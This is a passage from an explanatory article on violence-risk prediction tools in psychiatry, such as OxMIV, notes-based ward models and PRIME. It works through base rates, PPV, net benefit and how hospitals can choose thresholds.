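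A previous conviction for violent crime had by far the largest effect, multiplying the odds of violent crime within a year by five. Being male multiplied them by 2.3, and each additional ten years of age cut them by 37%. Other predictors include alcohol and drug problems, self-harm, welfare benefits, income, and crime or substance use in the family. Patients who had received an antipsychotic in the previous six months had 38% lower odds. That fits with treatment preventing violence, but patients who collect their medication may differ from the others in many ways.

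In the test regions, the AUC was 0.89. At a threshold of 5%, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 94%, PPV 11% and NPV over 99%. In the whole cohort, 1,050 patients had a violent conviction within the year. Of these, 830 were in the group used to build the model, which leaves 220 in the test regions. A sensitivity of 62% means the model correctly flagged about 136 of those 220. The published specificity and PPV, which are both rounded, are consistent with about 1,050 false positives.

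| | Violent conviction within a year | No violent conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 136 | about 1,050 | about 1,190 |
| Not flagged | 84 | about 15,120 | about 15,200 |
| Total | 220 | 16,167 | 16,387 |

Patients flagged by OxMIV had about 9.5 times the odds of a violent conviction that patients had overall, a strong result for this field. Even so, about eight in nine flagged patients had no violent conviction, and the tool missed 84 of the 220 patients who offended. Fazel and colleagues recommend it mainly for identifying people at low risk, and 0.55% of unflagged patients were convicted, compared with 1.3% of all patients.

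The test may also slightly overstate how well OxMIV works. Models usually do worse on new patients, but OxMIV's sensitivity was higher in the test regions (62%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 68%) than in the group used to build it (49%, 45% to 52%), and the intervals don't overlap. With a sensitivity of 49%, the tool would have found about 108 of the 220 offenders, and its PPV would have been 9%.

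The test regions also shared a country, legal system and set of registers with the rest of the data, so testing on them was a mild form of external validation. The Dutch patients described earlier were a harder test, and the AUC for them was only 0.67. The Brier score in the test regions was 0.0120, only slightly better than the 0.0132 that would result from predicting the average risk for every patient.

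### Predicting violence on a ward

Models for psychiatric wards predict more common events over shorter periods. *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment* (Menger, Spruit and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained on psychiatrists' and nurses' notes from two Dutch hospitals, one in Utrecht and one in the Rotterdam area. The notes ran from four weeks before admission to the end of the first 24 hours. From these, the models predicted whether the patient would then threaten or attack someone, verbally or physically, before the end of the fourth week. Staff reported at least one such incident in 290 of 3,189 admissions in Utrecht (9.1%) and 247 of 3,253 in Rotterdam (7.6%).

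The method uses one algorithm to turn a patient's notes into a list of numbers that reflects the wording and, to some extent, the order and context of the words. A second algorithm, a support vector machine, finds the boundary that best separates the violent admissions from the others. Menger and colleagues kept all of a patient's admissions in the same part of the data, which avoids one of the leaks described earlier. They trained a separate model at each hospital and then tested each one on the other hospital's data.

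| Patients in | Model trained in | AUC | Admissions flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.80 | 285 | 97 | 193 | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.76 | 242 | 83 | 164 | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.72 | 289 | 72 | 218 | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.64 | 246 | 33 | 214 | 13% |

At the site where each model was developed, about a third of the admissions it flagged were violent, and it missed two-thirds of the violent admissions. The results from testing each model at the other site matter most to a hospital considering buying a finished product. The Utrecht model's PPV in Rotterdam was 13%, compared with nearly 8% for picking admissions at random. The Rotterdam model did better in Utrecht, but a buyer could not have predicted from the original sites' results which model would perform better elsewhere.

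Even the swapped results may overstate how well the models would perform in practice. In all four tests, the number of flags is almost the same as the number of violent admissions (for instance, 285 flags and 290 violent admissions). This suggests that the researchers set each threshold to match the local rate of violence. A hospital that installed a model with its original threshold might get far more or far fewer flags.

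Some of the correct flags might not have told staff anything new. The terms most closely linked with violence included "emergency medication" in Utrecht and "seclusion room" in Rotterdam. Using such words from the first day is legitimate, because staff wrote them before the prediction period. But a nurse who has just helped to seclude a patient already knows that he may be violent. If he then is, the flag still counts as correct when the PPV of 34% is calculated. Nobody has measured how many of the 97 correct flags in Utrecht would have given staff new information.

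(Anyone who takes these results from the meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues should know that its table swaps the sensitivity and specificity of the exchanged models. It lists a sensitivity of 92.5% in Utrecht, where the imported model in fact missed three-quarters of the violent admissions.)

A model can make a new prediction every day rather than one per admission. PRIME does this at the Waypoint Centre, a psychiatric hospital in Ontario with both forensic and non-forensic patients. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early warning system. PRIME is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's recent days in order and carries information forward from each day to the next. It uses up to a week of records to predict whether an adverse event will occur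 in the next 24 hours. Adverse events include self-harm and suicide attempts as well as violence, so PRIME's results don't show how well it predicts violence alone.

The researchers trained the final model on records from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on records from January to August 2024. The test covered 900 patients, 48,313 patient-days and 2,106 adverse events. If no two events fell on the same patient-day, the base rate was 4.4% per day. The article gives the AUC as 0.83 in one place and 0.81 in another, and the overall recall (sensitivity) as 0.30. The overall recall can't be quite right, because it should lie between the figures for the two age groups in the same table, which are 0.32 for patients aged 18 to 65 and 0.38 for older patients.

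Dolatabadi and colleagues judged the model by its AUC and recall, without a false positive rate. A recall of 0.30 means about 632 correct flags, and the PPV then depends on how many of the 46,207 days without an event the model also flagged:

- With a false positive rate of 2%, there would be 924 false alarms and the PPV would be 41%.
- With a false positive rate of 5%, there would be 2,310 false alarms and the PPV would be 21%.

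If the scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate would be 3% to 4% and the PPV would be between 26% and 31%. The bell curve is only a guess, and the hospital could replace it with a count from its own files in an afternoon.

During the test period, the hospital averaged about 208 patients and about nine adverse events a day. PRIME would produce between seven and 13 flags a day, of which about three would be correct. About six events a day would happen to patients it had not flagged.

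Dolatabadi and colleagues read the model's Brier score of 0.036 as strong calibration. Predicting a 4.4% risk for every patient every day would have scored 0.042, so the model's score is about 14% better. Their calibration curve followed the ideal line closely, which is better evidence that the predicted risks are about right.

Much of PRIME's ability to rank patients seems to come from data on their previous incidents. Its AUC was 0.62 among patients with no incidents in the training period. The hospital's nurses use a seven-item checklist, the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, which had an AUC of 0.61 on the same data. This is an imperfect comparison with PRIME, because the checklist is meant to predict aggression and the test also counted self-harm and suicide attempts as outcomes.

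### Why flags are right more often on wards

The next table gives the main results per 1,000 people, admissions or patient-days. The counts in the first row assume the median base rate in the meta-analysis, and those for PRIME assume a false positive rate of 5%.

| Tool and test | With the outcome | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed | PPV | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
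| Violence instruments (Fazel, Singh and colleagues) | 320 | 730 | 294 | 26 | 40% | 1.4 |
| Five-item screen, one year (Singh and colleagues) | 7 | 645 | 6 | 1 | 1% | 1.4 |
| OxMIV, test regions (Fazel and colleagues) | 13 | 72 | 8 | 5 | 11% | 9.5 |
| Notes model, Utrecht (Menger and colleagues) | 91 | 89 | 30 | 61 | 34% | 5.2 |
| Notes model, Rotterdam (Menger and colleagues) | 76 | 74 | 26 | 50 | 34% | 6.4 |
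| Utrecht model used in Rotterdam (Menger and colleagues) | 76 | 76 | 10 | 66 | 13% | 1.9 |
| PRIME, patient-days (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 44 | 61 | 13 | 31 | 21% | 6 |

OxMIV has the highest likelihood ratio in the table, but its PPV is a third of the Utrecht model's because the outcome was much rarer among its patients (1.3%, compared with 9.1% in Utrecht). If OxMIV had kept its likelihood ratio of 9.5 at Utrecht's base rate, its PPV would have been 49%. The Utrecht model's PPV would have been about 7% at OxMIV's base rate.

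In practice, neither tool would keep the same likelihood ratio after such a move, because the patients differ so much. In the group used to build OxMIV, half of the patients were women, 69% were outpatients, and only 16% had a conviction for violence. A national group like this includes many people whom almost any method would rank as low risk, such as a 55-year-old woman with no criminal record, and this makes a high AUC easier to achieve. It is harder to separate high-risk from low-risk patients on an acute ward, since many are there because somebody was already worried about them.

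The outcomes differ at least as much as the patients. A positive prediction from OxMIV counts as correct only if the police and a court act within a year, whereas the Dutch models need only a nurse's form reporting a threat. The PPVs of 34% for a threat or an attack and 11% for a criminal conviction therefore don't show that the notes models are three times as good. Some of the patients counted as false positives for OxMIV had probably hit someone without being convicted.

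Models can also achieve a high PPV outside hospital wards. Watts and colleagues list a study of 780 patients with psychosis from inner-city services in the UK, of whom 158 (20%) were violent within two years. A logistic regression flagged only 19% of the violent patients, but 49% of the patients it flagged were violent. Of 1,000 such patients, it would flag 79, of whom 39 would be violent, and miss another 164 who would be violent. The PPV was high because the base rate was high and the model flagged few patients.

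### Whether newer models produce fewer false alarms

For the PPV to rise much at a given base rate, a new model has to wrongly flag far fewer patients while still flagging those who become violent. Many machine learning studies are little help in judging whether models can do this, because they classify patients by past violence. Parsaei, Arvin and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for prediction of violent behaviors in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, found 18 studies with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.95. Only four predicted violence during the current admission. Nine classified patients by whether they had been violent before admission, and another four by their records of violence since the illness began. Eight of the 18 used the same set of offender patients, so their findings are not independent.

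Classifying patients by past violence can help researchers learn about risk factors, but it can't provide the PPV a nurse needs, because the nurse already knows the patient's history and wants to know whether the patient will be violent next week.

The same problem affects the pooled results. Watts and colleagues combined nine studies, most of which predicted reoffending or classified offenders by what they had done. Average sensitivity and specificity were both about 73%. If those averages held on a ward with a 5% base rate, a model would flag 294 of 1,000 patients, 37 of them correctly, and miss 13 who became violent. Its PPV would be about 13%, slightly lower than the 16% of the nurse's imaginary software.

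In *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 346 inpatients with schizophrenia in the Chinese province of Liaoning. They trained one model on 18 facts about each patient's history and another on nurses' weekly ratings of 39 kinds of behaviour, such as anger and insomnia, then took a weighted average of the two models' predictions. Using separate models was meant to stop fixed facts, such as past violence, from outweighing recent changes in a patient's behaviour. The combined model had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for each model alone.

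The model's sensitivity was 78.38% and its specificity 83.58%, which correspond to correctly classifying 29 of 37 violent patients and 56 of 67 others. It therefore flagged 40 patients, 29 of them correctly, for a PPV of 73%. But 36% of the patients in this study were violent. With a base rate of 5%, the same model would flag 195 of 1,000 patients, 39 of them correctly, and miss 11 violent patients, so its PPV would be 20%. Because the test included only 67 non-violent patients, the true specificity could be anywhere from 73% to 91%, which would put the PPV at a 5% base rate between about 13% and 30%.

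Meng and colleagues also excluded patients whose first violent incident came in their first week, because the nurses had not yet rated them. This sensibly ensured that the ratings came before the violence, but it means the model cannot predict violence in the first week, when nearly half of the physical attacks on the Swiss wards described earlier took place.

More than other models, language models can be considered a new kind of tool, because they can process a whole admission note instead of a checklist. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A highly scalable deep learning language model for common risks prediction*, trained one on the records of 7,451 patients in Shanghai. Their software converts test results, prescriptions and questionnaire scores into text so that the model can process them along with the doctor's first note. The model predicts several outcomes at once. It predicted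 high impulsivity within seven days, which applied to 7.9% of patients, with an AUC of 0.90.

An AUC of 0.90 could give a useful PPV. On the bell-curve assumption and with a false positive rate of 10%, the model would flag 148 of 1,000 patients, 55 of them correctly, and miss 24, a PPV of about 38%. However, a flag counted as correct if the patient scored 5 or more on a risk scale that nurses and clinicians filled in, partly from the patient's records and their own judgement. The model was therefore predicting whether staff would consider a patient risky, partly from what a doctor had written about the same patient. Staff also decide when to use physical restraint, which the model predicted with an AUC of 0.92 over the same seven days. Zhu and colleagues also excluded patients who stayed for less than 180 days, which would rule out most people on an acute ward in Europe.

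Language models have shown no clear advantage over older methods in predicting recorded incidents. The review by Kozhevnikova and colleagues lists an American model from 2024 that used BERT, a language model from Google, to read clinical notes. Its AUC was 0.78, about the same as the Dutch models of 2019 achieved with older methods in the hospitals where they were developed. These AUCs come from different hospitals and outcomes, so they can't establish which method is better, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

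Comparisons of models on the same patients are more informative, and complex models don't consistently do better in them. Meng and colleagues tried six algorithms, including a neural network, a random forest and gradient boosting, and the best was an ordinary logistic regression with a penalty for complexity. PRIME did beat gradient boosting, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.51 on patients not used in training, but the size of that gap is hard to believe. Gradient boosting is normally a strong method for this kind of data, and an AUC of 0.51 would mean that it learned almost nothing from a week of records. Its recall was 0.02, and averaging that with a specificity close to 100% gives 0.51. The researchers may therefore have calculated this AUC from yes-or-no flags at a badly chosen threshold, which would make it a poor measure of how well gradient boosting ranked patients.

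Kozhevnikova and colleagues think black-box models are unlikely to beat simpler ones on routine records with a moderate number of predictors, and advise keeping them for large and complex data. Clinical notes are the obvious example of such data. Any improvement in prediction will probably come from information that the older scores never used, such as how a patient slept last night, rather than from a better way of combining age, sex and past convictions.

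The same review lists one result that would change this assessment if confirmed, a Chinese random forest from 2023 with an AUC of 0.96 for violence by inpatients, based on 611 violent patients and 19 predictors. On the bell-curve assumption, such a model could find 80% of violent patients with a false positive rate of 5%. At a base rate of 5%, its PPV would be 46%. But nobody has published a calibration result for it or a test at another hospital. According to Parsaei and colleagues, it also defined violence by a total score on an aggression scale, which patients could reach through various kinds of behaviour, whoever or whatever the target was.

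How much the better-documented models must improve for half of their flags to be correct depends on what they predict. In the Swedish test regions, OxMIV would need a likelihood ratio of about 73 instead of 9.5. At its current sensitivity of 62%, its specificity would have to rise from about 94% to 99.2%, with fewer than one-seventh as many false alarms. The Utrecht model would need a ratio of 10 instead of 5.2. It could reach that by halving its false alarms, from 6.5% of non-violent admissions to 3.3%, while still identifying the same third of violent admissions.

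Work on clinical notes could realistically halve the false alarms on a ward in the next few years. A sevenfold cut in false alarms for violent crime is unrealistic, at least with register data, because the tool already uses the best predictors and there is no obvious source of such a large improvement. On current evidence, a hospital can expect about one flag in three to be correct with a model trained on its own wards, and perhaps one in four to one in eight with a model trained on another hospital's wards.

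## Choosing the threshold

Every PPV in the previous section depends on a threshold, which the researchers usually chose. A hospital that installs a tool can often set a different threshold. The right one depends on how well the tool predicts violence and on what staff will do when it flags a patient.

### What changes when the threshold moves

The five-item Swedish screen for patients with schizophrenia is a good example because Singh and colleagues published the counts at every cut-off. They had five full years of follow-up for 5,666 patients, of whom 224 (4.0%) had a violent conviction in that time.

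| Points needed for a flag | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,183 | 216 | 8 | 96% | 9% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 3,683 | 202 | 22 | 90% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 1,818 | 138 | 86 | 62% | 69% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 730 | 64 | 160 | 29% | 88% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 196 | 15 | 209 | 7% | 97% | 7.7% |

Raising the cut-off from two points to four removes 2,815 false alarms and lifts the PPV from 5.5% to 8.8%. It also raises the number of missed patients from 22 to 160.

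PPV usually rises with the threshold, and *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) describes it as rising towards 100%, but it falls in the last row of the table. Raising the threshold increases PPV only if the patients who are no longer flagged were violent less often than those who still are. Here, 49 of the 534 patients with exactly four points had a conviction (9.2%), compared with 7.7% of those with all five. Chance could explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the 7.7% runs from 4.7% to 12.2%. A buyer should be wary of any PPV quoted for a very high threshold that few patients reached.

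The PPV is also an average over everyone flagged, and patients who only just meet the threshold have a lower risk than that average. At a cut-off of two points the PPV is 5.5%, but only 64 of the 1,865 patients with exactly two points (3.4%) had a conviction. A hospital choosing between cut-offs of two and three points is deciding whether to flag these patients, so 3.4% is the relevant figure for that choice.

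### Working out the threshold from two costs

Staff can make two mistakes with any patient. They can intervene when he would not have been violent, at a cost of C, or fail to intervene when he would have been, at a cost of M. If his risk is p, flagging him costs (1 − p) × C on average and leaving him unflagged costs p × M. Flagging is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

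flag when p > C ÷ (C + M)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule from the profit of treating someone who needs it and the loss from treating someone who does not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the profit to the loss. At a threshold of 10%, a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless intervention. The ratio is 19 to 1 at a threshold of 5%, 4 to 1 at 20% and 1 to 1 at 50%.

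M is easy to overestimate because it is only the extra harm from leaving a violent patient unflagged, and some harm may happen even if he is flagged. Wynants and colleagues use the example of a model for ovarian cancer, measuring harm by the percentage of women who die or become severely ill. They put that at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for needless surgery. M is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that would have produced the fewest errors in their data was 31%, which is far too high if missing a cancer does 16 times as much extra harm as an unnecessary operation.

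The same reasoning applies when the intervention may fail to prevent an assault. Suppose that an assault is 20 times as bad as the intervention, and that everyone flagged bears the burden of the intervention. If the intervention prevents half of the assaults, it is worth using on patients with more than a 10% risk of committing one. If it prevents a quarter of them, the threshold rises to 20%, and if it prevents fewer than one in 20, no patient's risk is high enough. A hospital therefore can't determine its threshold without knowing how well its intervention works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a similar example of a heart drug, where doubling the drug's effect halves the threshold.

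The rule also assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated. OxMIV's predictions were far too low for patients in the English early psychosis services, so Whiting and colleagues added 2.0 to everyone's log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A service that used the uncorrected version with a 10% threshold would have flagged only people whose corrected risk was above about 45%. It would have intended to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless intervention, but in effect would have treated it as only 1.2 times as bad.

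### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a hospital has settled on a threshold, it can put true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

The last term is C divided by M. At a threshold of 10%, it is one-ninth, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

Per 1,000 patients, the nurse's software flags 35 who become violent and 190 who do not. At a 10% threshold, nine false positives cancel out one true positive, so the net benefit is (35 − 190 ÷ 9) ÷ 1,000, or 0.014. This is the same as finding 14 violent patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At a 20% threshold, four false positives cancel out one true positive and the net benefit is −0.0125, so the ward would do better to ignore the flags. The net benefit of a fixed set of flags reaches zero when the threshold equals the PPV, here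 15.6%. The same software could therefore be useful for deciding whom to check on first, but do more harm than good if every flag led to continuous observation.

Vickers and Elkin introduced this way of judging models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for each tool, as well as for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. For a model with a graded score, the analyst flags patients again at each threshold, so each point on the curve shows the model's net benefit for a hospital that weighs false alarms against missed violence as that threshold implies.

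Vickers and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a range of reasonable thresholds, then checking whether the tool has the highest net benefit across that range. They report that some researchers instead find the range where their model looks best and then tell clinicians to use a threshold from it. This can't work because the net benefit curve doesn't measure how bad a needless intervention is.

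The calculation can also include the burden of the assessment. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) subtracts 1/N from the net benefit, where N is the largest number of patients one would assess to find a single case if the test were perfect. Singh and colleagues cite a survey in which a structured violence assessment took 15 hours on average. If a hospital would carry out at most 50 such assessments to find one violent patient, it should subtract 0.02. A 15-hour assessment as accurate as the nurse's software would then have a negative net benefit even at a 10% threshold.

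*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) examined 32 performance measures and recommended net benefit with a decision curve as one of four essentials, along with the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of predicted risks for each outcome group. It found that unless the threshold is 50% or the base rate, accuracy, F1 and every other classification measure are "improper", meaning that a model with incorrect predicted risks can score better than one with correct risks.

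### The English early psychosis study

Whiting and colleagues compared OxMIV with what clinicians wrote in their notes at the time. The next table gives counts reconstructed from the study's percentages and adds two crude rules that require no tool.

| Who gets a flag | Flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | PPV | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxMIV risk of 10% or more | 438 | 93 | 345 | 21% | 0.048 |
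| People whom clinicians noted as a risk | 167 | 52 | 115 | 31% | 0.034 |
| Everyone | 1,145 | 131 | 1,014 | 11% | 0.016 |
| Every man | 687 | 109 | 578 | 16% | 0.039 |
| Anyone with a known violent offence | 103 | 36 | 67 | 35% | 0.025 |

(The published PPV for OxMIV is 22%. The difference comes from rounding.)

OxMIV has a higher net benefit than the clinicians despite its lower PPV, because it flags 41 more of the violent people. It also raises 230 more false alarms, or 5.6 for each extra person found. Those false alarms are worth accepting if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, but not if it is only four times as bad.

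The same arithmetic gives the range of cost ratios over which each set of flags is best:

- If a missed case is more than about 18 times as bad as a needless intervention, the service should intervene with everyone.
- Between about 5.6 and 18 times, it should follow OxMIV.
- Between about 2.2 and 5.6 times, it should follow the clinicians.
- Below 2.2 times, it should intervene with nobody.

This list keeps OxMIV's cut-off at 10% throughout. A decision curve is a fairer test of the tool because it varies the cut-off according to the relative harms of false positives and false negatives. Using this method, Whiting and colleagues found that OxMIV had a higher net benefit than intervening with everyone or with nobody at cut-offs from 5% to 35%, and they report that it also had a higher net benefit than the clinicians.

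It is less clear that OxMIV was better than the clinicians at telling violent people from the rest. The clinicians found 40% of the violent people and wrongly flagged 11% of the non-violent ones. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a tool with OxMIV's AUC of 0.75 would also find about 40% if it wrongly flagged 11%. The assumption seems reasonable here because it reproduces OxMIV's published sensitivity at the 10% cut-off almost exactly. If so, the higher sensitivity reported in the study came almost entirely from a lower threshold. The clinicians might have flagged far more people and done just as well if they had been asked to note everyone with at least a 10% chance of violence. Instead, they were writing ordinary notes, which the researchers later sorted into "risk identified" or not.

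OxMIV may still add to clinicians' judgement. The 79 violent people whom the clinicians missed had an average OxMIV risk of 18%, so the tool would have picked up many of them. Clinicians also noted a risk in only 52% of the 103 people who had disclosed a violent offence, and 36 of those 103 went on to be violent.

The row for men shows that flagging every man has a higher net benefit than following the clinicians. OxMIV improves on that rule by only 0.009, equivalent to finding nine more violent people per 1,000. No service would flag every man, but a 10% threshold favours any method that flags many people. A vendor who shows that a tool beats clinicians at that threshold should therefore also show that it beats a rule based on sex, or on age and sex.

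### Three common shortcuts

Many researchers choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This lets them avoid specifying a base rate or deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false positive. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising the index implicitly treats a missed case as worse by a factor equal to the odds against the outcome. That factor is 4 at a base rate of 20% and 99 at a base rate of 1%. This weighting is hard to justify, because an assault does no more harm on a ward where assaults are rare.

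For a calibrated model, using the index amounts to setting the threshold at the base rate. Whiting and colleagues wrote that cut-offs of 10% to 12.5% gave the most balance between sensitivity and specificity, and their base rate was 11.4%. The 10% threshold may be sensible, but this balance isn't evidence for it. On the Swedish screen, using the index would give a cut-off of three points. Singh and colleagues chose two because they judged missing an offender to be worse than assessing someone unnecessarily. Smits accepts that the index can suit screening for a rare condition when a positive result leads only to another appointment.

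A second shortcut is to set the threshold by staff capacity. If a team has time for 730 of the 5,666 Swedish patients, it must use a cut-off of four points. It will then assess people with four points, whose risk was 9.2%, and turn away those with three, whose risk was 6.8%. That makes sense only if missing an offender is between about 10 and 14 times as bad as assessing someone needlessly. A team that considers it 30 times as bad is turning people away for lack of staff, and has a reason to hire more. Capacity still matters, though. Wynants and colleagues note that a false positive does more harm where waiting lists are long, because it delays somebody who needs the place.

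A threshold set by capacity also changes from week to week, so the software may flag a patient in a quiet week but not in a busy one, even though his risk is the same. "Priority list" would be a more accurate name for the result than "list of high-risk patients".

The third shortcut is to demand a minimum PPV. Suppose a hospital decides that an intervention is justified only if at least 25% of flagged patients would be violent. It has ten patients with a risk of 70% and 30 with a risk of 10%. If it flags all 40, it can expect ten of them to be violent, so the PPV is exactly 25% and meets the rule. But 30 of those patients have a risk well below 25%, and the rule allows the hospital to flag them only because the other ten have a much higher risk. At a threshold of 25%, three false positives cancel out one true positive. Flagging all 40 therefore has no net benefit (10 − 30 ÷ 3 = 0), whereas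 flagging only the ten is worth six true positives (7 − 3 ÷ 3). A minimum PPV is a useful safeguard against a tool that does more harm than good, but the hospital still needs a threshold for each patient's own predicted risk.

### Screening in two stages

Using a quick screen first and then a fuller assessment, as Singh and colleagues intended, can raise the PPV a good deal. Suppose there are 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, the quick screen has 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and the fuller assessment has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

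The screen flags 90 of the 100 violent patients and 3,960 of the 9,900 others. If the fuller assessment's errors are independent of the screen's, it then flags 80% of the 90 (72 patients) and 20% of the 3,960 (792 patients). This raises the PPV from 2.2% after the screen alone to 8.3%. The combined likelihood ratio is the product of the two stages' ratios, 2.25 × 4 = 9.

The two stages are unlikely to be independent if they use the same predictors. A 25-year-old man with a criminal record who has not hit anyone since will score as higher risk on the screen, and again on a fuller assessment that also relies on age, sex and past offences. At the extreme, the screen has already flagged every patient the second stage would flag.

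| Arrangement | Fuller assessments | Flagged at the end | Rightly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller assessment for everyone | 10,000 | 2,060 | 80 | 20 | 3.9% |
| Two stages, independent errors | 4,050 | 864 | 72 | 28 | 8.3% |
| Two stages, halfway between | 4,050 | 1,462 | 76 | 24 | 5.2% |
| Two stages, fully shared errors | 4,050 | 2,060 | 80 | 20 | 3.9% |

If the screen and the fuller assessment share all their errors, the screen doesn't improve the final flags. It still saves 5,950 assessments, or about 89,000 hours at 15 hours each, and misses none of the violent patients whom the fuller assessment would have found. If their errors are independent, the screen saves the same number of assessments and doubles the PPV, but the hospital misses eight more violent patients because anyone the screen clears never gets the fuller assessment.

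A hospital that wants a higher PPV should therefore choose a second stage that uses new information. Singh and colleagues mention several things their screen leaves out, including whether the patient takes his medication, has persecutory delusions, or hears voices commanding him to act. They also point out that every young man gets at least two points, so the screen can't separate the violent ones from the rest in the group where violence is the greatest problem. The second assessor should preferably not know the first score, because they may be inclined to agree after reading "high risk".

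A hospital can measure how much the errors overlap by running both stages on the same few hundred patients, including some the screen cleared, and counting the non-violent patients each stage flags. Multiplying two published specificities assumes the most favourable case.

### Whether tools are good at identifying low risk

Most of a high NPV can come from the base rate, as with the Swedish screen, yet developers whose tool has a poor PPV often quote an NPV of 95% or 99% as evidence that it is at least good at finding low-risk patients. At a base rate of 1%, classifying every patient as low risk gives an NPV of 99%. Even a tool that flags violent patients less often than others can come close. If it flags only 10 of 100 violent patients and wrongly flags 20% of 9,900 others, its NPV is 98.9%.

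Comparing the rate of violence among unflagged patients with the base rate is a better test than negative predictive value (NPV). On the Swedish screen, 1.1% of patients with fewer than two points had a violent conviction within five years, just over a quarter of the overall rate of 4.0%. In the English services, 5.4% of the patients OxMIV left unflagged were violent, about half the overall rate of 11.4%, compared with 8.1% of those for whom clinicians had noted no risk. The difference is harder to see in the NPVs, which were 95% for OxMIV and 92% for the clinicians, because classifying everyone as safe would have given an NPV of 89%.

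The claim is partly true, more so for the Swedish screen than for OxMIV in England. But any tool can achieve a very low rate of violence among unflagged patients by flagging many patients, as the Swedish screen did.

A low-risk label also has to change what somebody does. If staff would not have intervened with a patient at a 1% risk anyway, learning that his risk is only 0.3% makes no difference to him. The label is useful where the usual practice is to intervene with everyone. When Singh and colleagues designed their screen, British and American guidelines recommended assessing violence risk in every patient with schizophrenia. Compared with that, the screen would have spared 1,961 people a needless assessment and missed 22 who offended within five years, or 89 assessments saved for each offender missed. Whether that is a good bargain again depends on the cost ratio. (They add that nobody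 should use a low score to ration treatment for the illness itself.)

Vickers and colleagues suggest expressing net benefit as interventions avoided when the alternative is to intervene with everyone. For OxMIV in England, at a 10% threshold, the result is 29 fewer needless interventions per 100 people, after allowing for the violent people the tool missed. This figure supports a claim about low risk much better than an NPV does.

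### Who should set the cost ratio

In most of medicine, false positives and missed cases both harm the patient. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy risks either an unnecessary procedure or an undetected cancer, so Wynants and colleagues can reasonably say that patients' values matter more than doctors'. When the prediction is of violence, a false positive harms the patient, but a missed case mostly harms whoever he attacks. The hospital also has its own interests, because it will face an inquiry if an unflagged patient kills someone but probably no consequences if it watches a harmless patient for a month.

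Ogonah and colleagues describe the same conflict in forensic services, where high sensitivity appeals to politicians and high specificity protects patients' rights. They advise against using a tool to decide length of stay unless it has shown high sensitivity, or to plan discharge unless it has shown high specificity. They also say the benchmarks for both still need clarifying. A general benchmark is unlikely to emerge, because the sensitivity and specificity a hospital needs depend on its base rate and on what it does to the people it flags.

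A few researchers have asked people directly what threshold they would use. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003) reports a survey of 26 American judges, who chose from five risk classes the one at which they would order short-term commitment of someone as a danger to others. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the class with a 26% likelihood of a violent act. This implies that they consider failing to commit a violent person a little under three times as bad as committing a harmless one. Because there were only five classes, their true threshold could be quite different. The people OxMIV flagged in England had an average rate of 21%, so on the whole they would still fall below the 26% threshold.

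In *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, Mossman and Hart (1993) asked people whether they would rather spend three days in hospital or face an attacker with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority chose the attacker. Anyone in that minority should want a threshold above 50% for a three-day commitment. Mossman and Hart concluded that their subjects' views implied strict commitment policies, under which a large share of potentially violent people would go free. These were two small pilot studies, and people who have never been held on a ward may think it is better or worse than it is.

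People's decisions also imply a ratio between the harm of a missed case and that of a false alarm. Singh and colleagues' cut-off of two points gives the highest net benefit over five years only if a missed offender is between 28 and 89 times as bad as a needless assessment. Judging by the bell curve, the English clinicians noted a risk when it was above about 20%, as if a missed case were about four times as bad as a false alarm. Whiting and colleagues suspect that clinicians had crisis responses in mind, whereas the researchers were thinking of extra support, such as help with drug problems or housing. If so, the two groups may not disagree about violence. These ratios describe habits, which may come from a shortage of beds or fear of blame as easily as from a considered view.

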